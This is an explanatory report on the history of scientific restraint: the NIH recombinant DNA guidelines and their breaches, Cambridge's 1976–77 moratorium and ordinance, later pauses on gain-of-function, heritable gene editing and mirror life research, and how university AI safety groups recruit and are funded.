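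Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the researchers they funded, but the guidelines were not law, so companies using their own money could ignore them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Cook-Deegan attributes their failure to the growing belief that the risks were low, the first successes in copying useful genes, the work of the advisory committee, and lobbying by scientists. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other cities passed their own rules.

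### Compliance and breaches

Scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a violation could have gone undetected. But the field was small, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. The moratorium also lasted only seven months and covered a limited set of experiments.

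A commercial race to copy the insulin gene tested the guidelines. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, apparently did not realise that the director still had to certify it, and used it to copy the rat insulin gene. His laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but continued the work into March.

Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of his department discussed the problem with the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid. UCSF announced the success in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only when *Science* reported it in September. The university and the NIH investigated but took no further action. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if the news had come out that spring.

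The breach endangered nobody, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than its certified replacement, but it suggests that competition was weakening respect for the rules. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who thought that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, an outspoken critic of the guidelines, faced an investigation because the NIH had no agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA funding for five months during the investigation. Investigators found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules, but the suspension gave researchers good reason to keep their paperwork in order.

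The only known deliberate breach of the guidelines came in 1980. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, inserted recombinant DNA into cells from two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, and returned the cells to their bodies. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. His offence against the patients was more serious than the breach, and a separate set of rules was supposed to protect them. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications for NIH funding.

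Genentech, the company that Boyer co-founded in 1976, found a legal way around the guidelines. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory because the DNA might carry unknown and harmful sequences. Genentech's partners instead built an artificial gene from chemicals, and in 1978 they used it to produce insulin in bacteria. Arthur Riggs, one of those partners, later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The switch to an artificial gene may have improved safety, because the scientists knew exactly what they had put into the bacteria.

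### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The NIH began loosening the guidelines in late 1978 and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions.

New evidence had made the feared accidents seem much less likely. Biologists showed that bacteria also exchange genes in nature, and that most animal genes contain introns, stretches of DNA that a cell must cut out of its copy of the gene before it can make the right protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a stray animal gene would rarely work in them. NIH scientists also gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

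This evidence was about accidents and was much less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because Genentech had just shown that a skilled team could design a gene that bacteria would use.

A less flattering explanation is that scientists controlled the rules that restricted them. In July 1976, 13 of the advisory committee's 14 members were scientists or physicians, and one of them, David Hogness, had signed the Berg letter. Another member, Roy Curtiss, warned at a public hearing that people might think the researchers had a vested interest. Cohen and other scientists lobbied against legislation, and universities and companies hoped to profit from the technique. By 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers were proposing to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary.

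New evidence probably explains most of the relaxation of the guidelines. In late 1978 the NIH added members with a wider range of views to the committee, and the rules then loosened faster than before. If control by insiders had been the main cause, adding outsiders should have slowed it.

Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, but their judgements were not independent. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Scientists in every country also had similar reasons to want fewer restrictions.

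The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, and considers the caution reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. Fredrickson was more critical of the Asilomar rules, which he thought had made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

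### The criticism that scientists narrowed the question

Signer and other critics objected that the biologists had reduced a public question to one of laboratory safety. Signer saw the issue as "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) makes the related argument that scientific self-regulation of this kind may protect scientists' freedom for a while but eventually breeds distrust.

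Asilomar's defenders can reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants barely agreed on containment in four days, and would not have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering as well. Their decisions were also not final. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a longer process that also involved city governments and ordinary citizens.

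That defence is good on safety, but the wider debate happened largely because politicians and activists insisted on it. The defence is weaker on commerce, because scientists at Asilomar could have discussed who would own the technique, and the few who knew about the patent application had reasons to keep quiet.

Leaving weapons out of the conference was easier to defend because the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning them, took effect a month later. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) treats the treaty and the conference as companion attempts at restraint. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

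In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for an anniversary conference, and this time the agenda included biological weapons and AI. According to Clark (2025) in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, said that some people remember the original meeting as a model of responsibility, others as a needless disruption of research, and others as a self-serving attempt to avoid regulation.

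The third view does not fit the Berg letter, whose signers asked a government agency to write rules. It better fits later events, when many of the same scientists fought legislation. Berg told a senator that the public controversy had become "nightmarish and disastrous". James Watson, another signer, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Their regret may have made other scientists less willing to raise doubts about their own work, although biologists did call for other moratoria later.

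The 2025 meeting led to 27 published statements on biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Each needed signatures from at least 30 participants. The statements are meant as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public, whereas the 1975 statement became interim policy for federally funded research within a day. This difference is some evidence for keeping the agenda narrow, as in 1975, but the 1975 organisers also had a funding agency waiting for their advice.

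## Cambridge, Massachusetts, and local control of genetic engineering

On 23 June 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research in the city. The NIH issued its guidelines for the research the same day. The council halted the riskier experiments for seven months while a board of residents studied them, and then made the NIH guidelines local law with some additions.

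### Harvard's laboratory

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the university announced the required public meeting that February in a local paper's classified advertisements. The notice mentioned plans to "renovate" space for work on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

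Some Harvard biologists, including the Nobel prizewinner George Wald, opposed the laboratory. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected, and Carroll Williams said he would move his office. The plan went to a committee that Harvard had set up during the Vietnam War to review controversial research, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe.

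Science for the People, the radical scientists' group, had argued since the Asilomar conference that the public should take part in these decisions. In the spring of 1976 its MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and publicised problems such as poor safety training and a lack of clean places to eat. It also warned that the Harvard laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a day-care centre. The city could act on this complaint because Massachusetts gave local governments broad powers over public health.

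On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Vellucci knew little about molecular biology, but he had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. His supporters lived mainly in industrial East Cambridge. He suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

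The first hearing took place 15 days after the article. Until then the city manager had seen no reason to get involved, because nobody had raised a health issue. This is strong evidence that the faculty critics and Science for the People prompted the city to intervene, though they needed a mayor who enjoyed confronting Harvard.

### The hearings and the moratorium

Residents packed City Hall, and high-school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. A transcript of MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows that Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. The biochemist Mark Ptashne spoke for Harvard. Critics including Hubbard and Jonathan King of MIT also testified.

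Mayor Vellucci warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. He made a better argument when he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel about an accident in his own town, Brookline. The dean admitted some sympathy with the mayor's position. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 moratorium, defended the research in a letter to the council, writing that it would in time bring far-reaching benefits (Berg, 1976).

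On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only experiments at the P3 and P4 containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but Time also reported that it applied to P3 research, so simpler experiments could probably continue. The council extended it in September, and it lasted until February.

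### A board of residents

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) wrote that he had decided against including supporters and opponents, because they would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and nearly everyone who understood the subject had an opinion on it.

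Sullivan instead chose residents from different parts of the city. They included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, an infectious disease physician, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who later chaired the board. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was close to Science for the People, so the board was a little less neutral than Sullivan suggested.

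The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. It met for about five months and cross-examined experts from both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a 2025 article on how historians recorded the dispute.

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research with more precautions than the NIH required. It declined to discuss the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its task, but it insisted that scientists should not decide questions of risk and benefit among themselves. Its members thought that being outsiders had made it easier to ignore the universities' fears of losing grants or staff. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*, Wald praised the board's work, as did Matthew Meselson,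 the Harvard biochemist who had debated him about the laboratory before 500 people.

The board's report weakens the objection that laypeople cannot judge technical risks, since its conclusions were close to those of the NIH's experts. However, the board had a narrow question, months to study it and several members with professional training. *Who Decides Who Decides?*, a 1977 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, raises a different objection, that a university would very likely set a precedent if it gave up its exclusive right to decide whether to do this research. Other towns followed Cambridge, but they mostly adopted the NIH's safety rules and did not try to decide which questions scientists could study.

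### What the ordinance added

The council adopted the board's recommendations on 7 February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance. The table compares the NIH guidelines with the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* (1977).

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
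|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | The NIH's laboratories, grant holders and contractors | Everyone doing recombinant DNA work in the city |
| Experiments needing P4 | Allowed in a P4 laboratory | Banned |
| University safety committees | Required | Had to include representatives of laboratory technicians |
| Training | Researchers had to train their staff | Workers had to complete specific safety training |
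| Outside oversight | NIH reviewers and advisory committee | The same, plus a Cambridge Biohazards Committee |

Harvard and MIT already had to follow the NIH guidelines, so the campaign affected their laboratories only by delaying work and adding rules. The largest legal change was extending the guidelines to privately funded work, but this had little effect until companies arrived three years later.

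Scientists still found the rules a burden. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance banned experiments the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." MIT had a P3 laboratory, but until Harvard finished building its own, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or farther away. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took important gene-copying experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. Some of the contested work thus moved to other laboratories with suitable containment.

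Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* that Harvard researchers also blamed the moratorium when the University of California beat them to a discovery in the spring of 1977. The discovery was probably the copying of the rat insulin gene. If so, the comparison is unfair to Cambridge, because the California team had broken the NIH guidelines during the work. There is no evidence that the moratorium prevented an accident, and by the summer of 1977 biologists had good reason to think the danger was small.

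### Ann Arbor and other towns

Scheffler credits Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan, with the first attempt by a city to regulate recombinant DNA. But *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) reports that the city discussed rules without enacting any. Berkeley, Princeton and Amherst, also university towns, passed rules in 1977 and 1978, as did the states of Maryland and New York.

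A major university nearby was not enough to produce a local law. Even in Cambridge, the moratorium passed by one vote and might well have failed under a less combative mayor.

### Why the federal bills failed

The local rules made many biologists want a federal law. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they urged Congress in the spring of 1977 to set uniform national standards, but they disliked the result. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed an 11-member national commission, with most members from outside biology, to license laboratories and set safety standards. The main House bill left regulation to the secretary of health, education and welfare.

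Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, brought together more than two dozen scientific groups to oppose Kennedy's bill. He argued that it would create a needless bureaucracy and give laypeople too much authority on local safety committees. The journalist Walter Sullivan reported in *Legislating the Laboratories* that 277 participants at two of that summer's Gordon Conferences signed protests. The bill's opponents had new evidence from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where about 50 specialists had agreed unanimously that adding DNA to the K12 strain of *E. coli* could not turn it into an epidemic germ.

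Some opponents compared the bills to the Soviet persecution of geneticists under Stalin. Walter Sullivan doubted this comparison, because Soviet officials had decreed which theories were true, whereas Congress was trying to decide which experiments were safe.

Harvard wanted a law, provided it overrode stricter local rules. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the override in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. The chairman of the House committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

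Kennedy and environmental groups defended local control, and in April 1978 The Harvard Crimson reported that Vellucci was going to Washington to defend it too. A White House adviser told Chira that Cambridge had found a "liveable compromise" that the administration would hate to override. This is direct evidence that the city's example influenced federal policy, although here it made a national law harder to agree on.

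In early 1978 House members tried a simpler bill. It would have applied the NIH's safety rules to everyone for two years, with a $5,000 civil penalty for violations. Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member, wrote in his memo *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the director of the NIH had endorsed the bill. He blamed the failure of the 1977 bills on endless amendments about procedure and on scientists who misunderstood how regulation worked. He expected the override clause to cause the most trouble for the new bill.

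Congress passed neither version. Scientists' lobbying was probably the main reason Kennedy's commission failed. It had less to do with the failure of the 1978 bill, which was much closer to what many scientists had asked for. By then, the dispute over local control and fading fear of the research probably mattered more. The administration considered using an existing law against communicable disease to regulate private research, but officials worried that this would exceed their authority or set a bad precedent.

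That left only state and local rules to bind privately funded companies. The gap soon mattered because commercial work came to account for at least 95 percent of the technique's use, according to Scheffler.

### Did local rules attract biotechnology companies?

Cambridge later became the centre of the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Feldman and Lowe's *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) argues that the city's strict ordinance unexpectedly made it friendly to business, which kept the industry there. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* also credits the city's policies with helping to make it a biotechnology capital.

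The best evidence for this claim comes from Biogen, which Gilbert and others had founded in 1978. When the company looked for an American site in 1980, one investor warned against Cambridge because of the safety committee. But a Biogen executive preferred Cambridge because it had already been through its dispute over recombinant DNA, whereas there was "uncertainty in surrounding communities".

Biogen's inquiry revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. The company worked with the city on new rules rather than exploit the lapse. It accepted inspections and fees but resisted an annual permit review, because a review could have closed a plant after the company had spent millions of dollars on it. The council passed the revised ordinance 8 to 1 in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed.

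The Genetics Institute, a company founded by Ptashne, first tried to locate in two neighbouring cities that had no rules on genetic engineering. It withdrew from Somerville after about 200 residents came to a meeting on its plans and the city seemed ready to consider a ban. After another dispute it opened a laboratory in Boston, but it had no room there for manufacturing, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

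There is also good evidence that other things mattered more. Biogen's scientific advisers thought the company had to be near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. The city had empty land and needed tax revenue. David Clem, a councillor who had questioned scientists at the 1976 hearings, later became the largest developer of biotechnology laboratories east of the Mississippi, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023).

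In California, by contrast, companies avoided regulation. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville because it expected Berkeley to pass rules. When Emeryville passed its own, the company stayed and hoped the city would not enforce them. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly for similar reasons. The San Francisco area still became one of the industry's two main early centres.

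Cambridge's rules probably helped it win companies from Somerville and Boston, but the companies wanted to be in the area because of Cambridge's universities. They valued the certainty of the rules more than their strictness. By 1982 even Vellucci wanted the jobs and tax revenue. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that before a public hearing Vellucci told him, "I'm going to roast you", but said not to worry, because he wanted the company in Cambridge.

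Banks and landlords later asked the Cambridge Biohazards Committee for proof that companies had official approval, and the industry's trade group encouraged other towns to copy the city's ordinance. About 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules by 2024. The version Cambridge adopted in 1993 keeps the NIH guidelines binding in the city even if the NIH abolishes them (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*, 2022).

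## Later attempts at restraint in biology

When biologists agreed to the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, few laboratories could do the experiments. The field later became larger, richer and more international. Since 2012 biologists have tried to restrain three other lines of work: experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, genetic changes that children would inherit, and mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

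### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. Supporters thought such "gain-of-function" experiments would show which natural viruses to watch for and help with vaccine design. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012 bird flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, halted the work for what they said would be 60 days. They resumed a year later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. This was the closest that later biologists came to repeating the 1974 moratorium, because the researchers halted experiments they themselves wanted to do.

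The second attempt came mainly from people who did not do the research themselves. In May 2014, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that the experiments put lives at risk for benefits that safer research could provide. That summer, several leading American laboratories had accidents or lapses involving anthrax, bird flu and smallpox. Lipsitch and others then formed the Cambridge Working Group. On 14 July, the Cambridge Working Group (2014) wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. It wanted scientists to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been properly assessed, and it suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point.

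Fouchier and Kawaoka were among 36 scientists who responded with their own statement, according to *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The group, which called itself Scientists for Science, said it was confident that the research could be done safely. Its members also thought the benefits were hard to weigh in advance, because useful results are often unexpected and build up over time.

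The researchers with the most to lose had signed the 1974 call for a halt, whereas in 2014 the best-known researchers in the field signed the opposing statement. The two camps overlapped, though. Two signers of the Cambridge statement wrote in a comment published in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) that one of them had also signed the opposing statement and that neither had ever supported a moratorium.

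The halt came instead from the White House, which on 17 October 2014 stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. It expected to settle on a permanent policy in 2015, according to Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now*, but the pause lasted until 19 December 2017. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause affected 21 projects. The NIH let ten of them go ahead before it ended, leaving eight influenza projects and three MERS projects still on hold.

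The pause came three months after the Cambridge statement and was roughly what the group had asked for. According to the minutes of the government's biosecurity advisers, the NSABB (2014), the accidents in federal laboratories had prompted calls for a review. The accidents probably explain the timing of the pause, and they had also brought the Cambridge group together. But if the critics had not had a proposal ready, the government might have tightened laboratory safety and let the experiments continue.

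After the pause, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the riskiest proposals one at a time before the NIH could fund them. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that Kawaoka immediately said his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do. In 2018 the department approved bird flu projects at both his laboratory and Fouchier's. The pause therefore delayed the most disputed work by about four years.

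### From review to prohibition

The Covid-19 pandemic revived the debate, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where the United States had funded research on bat viruses. In May 2024 the Biden administration extended the special reviews to more experiments. Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced them.

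The NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and then suspended existing projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. An NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis was an odd focus for a policy aimed at pandemic risks, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

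A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, if serious harm to society could result. A new independent board reviews borderline proposals. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

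The policy does not forbid privately funded work, which would take a new law, but it requires universities that receive federal life sciences money to report such work every year. It exempts most research done purely on computers.

Even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, thought the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The projects flagged in 2025 have to wait for detailed requirements from the NIH. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy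 changes for its researchers, still showed those requirements as pending.

The Cambridge group had asked for a temporary halt to a narrow set of experiments. Twelve years later the government imposed a broad, open-ended ban, mostly because of the pandemic and suspicions about Wuhan. The group had helped make gain-of-function research a recognised problem, but it had little control over what politicians did about it.

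The NIH may also soon replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of the 1974 moratorium. In August 2026 it proposed a policy covering all biohazards to take their place (*Request for Comment*, 2026). If the NIH adopts that policy, the old guidelines would still apply in Cambridge under the city's ordinance.

### Heritable gene editing

In 2012 researchers showed that they could use CRISPR, a system found in bacteria, to cut DNA at a chosen spot. CRISPR soon made gene editing much cheaper and easier. An edit made in an early embryo can end up in the eggs or sperm of the resulting person, who may then pass it on to their children.

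In March 2015 Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the organisers of Asilomar, wrote an article in *Science* with the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and 15 others. They strongly discouraged attempts to produce a child with edited genes while society discussed the question, but they supported laboratory research. A month later a Chinese team reported that it had edited human embryos, choosing ones that could not have developed into babies. That December an international summit in Washington called clinical use of such editing irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

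Nobody was responsible for enforcing this, and the message soon became less clear. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious inherited diseases, under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV usually uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. The twins therefore bore the risk of unintended genetic changes for very little medical benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019.

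He Jiankui cited the National Academies' report in his defence, though his experiment fell far short of its conditions. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 already barred clinics from using genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no serious penalties. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court instead convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and found that they had forged ethics documents. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years.

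The United States already had a stronger barrier. In late 2015 Congress forbade the Food and Drug Administration to consider any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Such clinical trials need the agency's permission, so the ban also stops private clinics. Congress has to renew it each year.

Scientists had little chance of stopping He Jiankui because they had no way to act on what they knew. Several American researchers had heard about his plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. His project also required only a fertility clinic, a few colleagues and some willing couples. Because it needed so few people, a norm against it could fail even with nearly universal support.

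But the norm did not collapse. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. In March 2019 Berg and 17 others asked countries to commit to a moratorium on clinical use, perhaps for five years. Governments never agreed on one, but in the seven years after He's announcement no other team reported the birth of an edited child. His prison sentence and lost career probably deterred people at least as much as the scientists' statements. Commercial interest may be a harder test of the norm. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

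### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can make small mirror-image proteins, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody can make one yet, but the RAND report *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

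In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it also found enough food, it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. The group argued that nobody should create such an organism unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts, but that research on mirror molecules could continue.

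One of the 38 was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell with money from the National Science Foundation and gave up the project. As with the Berg letter, the warning's signers included someone who had given up their own work, which made them hard to dismiss as outsiders. Another signer, the synthetic biologist John Glass, later said that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

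Scientists discussed the warning in 2025 at the Asilomar anniversary conference and at meetings in Paris and Manchester. They found it easier to agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium than to decide which earlier steps to forbid. For example, a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, could make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a step toward building a mirror cell.

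The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The scientists very probably caused this, since hardly anyone outside the field had discussed the danger before December 2024, though they were lucky that the government was already writing a ban on other dangerous research. The provision is only a footnote and does not mention ribosomes or other components. By September 2026 no government had passed a law against the research, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was justified so soon, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

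### Acting early and acting late

| | State of the technique when scientists called for restraint | Who could stop the work | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research | Two teams had succeeded | Researchers in 2012, then the US government as funder | Bird flu experiments for a year; some US-funded projects for up to 38 months from 2014, and others since 2025 |
| Heritable gene editing | Worked in animals; first human embryo experiments under way | Fertility clinics and national regulators | Attempts at pregnancy, with one known breach after three years |
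| Mirror life | One to three decades away | Funders and the few laboratories able to try | At least one early project, for about two years so far |

Researchers lose less by stopping early. Adamala gave up a project that was years from success, whereas Kawaoka and Fouchier had built their laboratories and reputations on the work that critics wanted to stop. A late halt also cannot undo what has been published. Both bird flu teams had described their experiments in journals by the middle of 2012, so other laboratories could learn from them throughout the American pause.

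The main objection to acting early is that the evidence is weaker. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, so the warning rests on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and immune systems. If the warning is wrong, a ban could deprive patients of useful drugs, and nobody would ever know which ones. Compliance has been good so far, but that is weak evidence that restraint will last, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the past two years. Scientists would have to keep refusing to build one for decades, while the tools got cheaper and people who had never heard of the original warning entered the field.

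Biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium even though recombinant DNA techniques already worked when they agreed to it. He Jiankui ignored the call for restraint on heritable editing, although it came before anyone is known to have tried for a pregnancy. The number of people who could do the work without outside help seems to matter at least as much as timing. Building a mirror cell would currently be a long and expensive project, so a handful of funders could block it by withholding money. Their power to do so will shrink as the methods improve. The Food and Drug Administration can keep anyone from legally editing a baby in the United States, even with private money, but no agency has similar power over a privately funded mirror cell.

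## University AI safety groups and student protests over AI

Students have organised over advanced AI in two largely separate ways. Some run university AI safety groups, which teach newcomers about the risks and help them find work on reducing them. Others have protested against AI development, or against their own universities' use of AI. The groups can name members who now work in AI safety, but they have no strong evidence of how many would have entered the field anyway. The protests had won few concessions by early December 2026.

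### From reading course to job

When Gabriel Mukobi announced Stanford's AI safety group in 2022, he drew his plan as a tree. A broad group of students would be the soil, and the most promising would rise through the trunk, according to the Anchorage Daily News. Georgia Tech’s AI Safety Initiative, which published a detailed account of its 2025–26 academic year as advice to other groups, works in much the same way:

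1. Newcomers take an introductory reading course, which the group calls a fellowship. Small cohorts discuss either technical research or policy.
2. Organisers look for people with unusual ability and commitment, and meet them one to one to talk about their careers. The group's leaders hold about four such meetings with new people each week.
3. Some members try a research project, either within the group or through an outside programme such as SPAR, which matches people new to the field with mentors.
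4. The strongest apply for competitive fellowships such as MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.
5. Some then find jobs at safety nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks or in government.

The group also invites speakers, and in spring 2026 a typical talk drew about 45 people in person and 10 online. But its organisers think the individual meetings matter more, because few students would leave a conventional career path just from reading blogs and listening to talks. One student who became an organiser after a dinner with another member is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

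### Growth and money

In July 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over the previous year and a half. In 2026, Chin and Rodskog's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* counted groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities. The number has clearly grown, but the counts do not give a growth rate because the first included Europe and the second covered only top American universities.

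Groups can also disappear. New York University had one in 2023, but Chin and Rodskog listed it in 2026 among universities without one. A founder has to speak in public, become known on campus as "the AI safety person" and give up a lot of time, usually with no one to share the work. Chin and Rodskog now search for students who might start a group instead of waiting for them to come forward.

Most of the known money for campus AI safety groups comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. By 2023 it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing AI safety talent, including think tanks, prizes and research grants as well as student groups. Its university fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year and added $14,500 towards their health insurance. Their groups could receive another $100,000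 a year for expenses. It also gave two Stanford professors more than $1.5 million for a research initiative that sponsored a student group.

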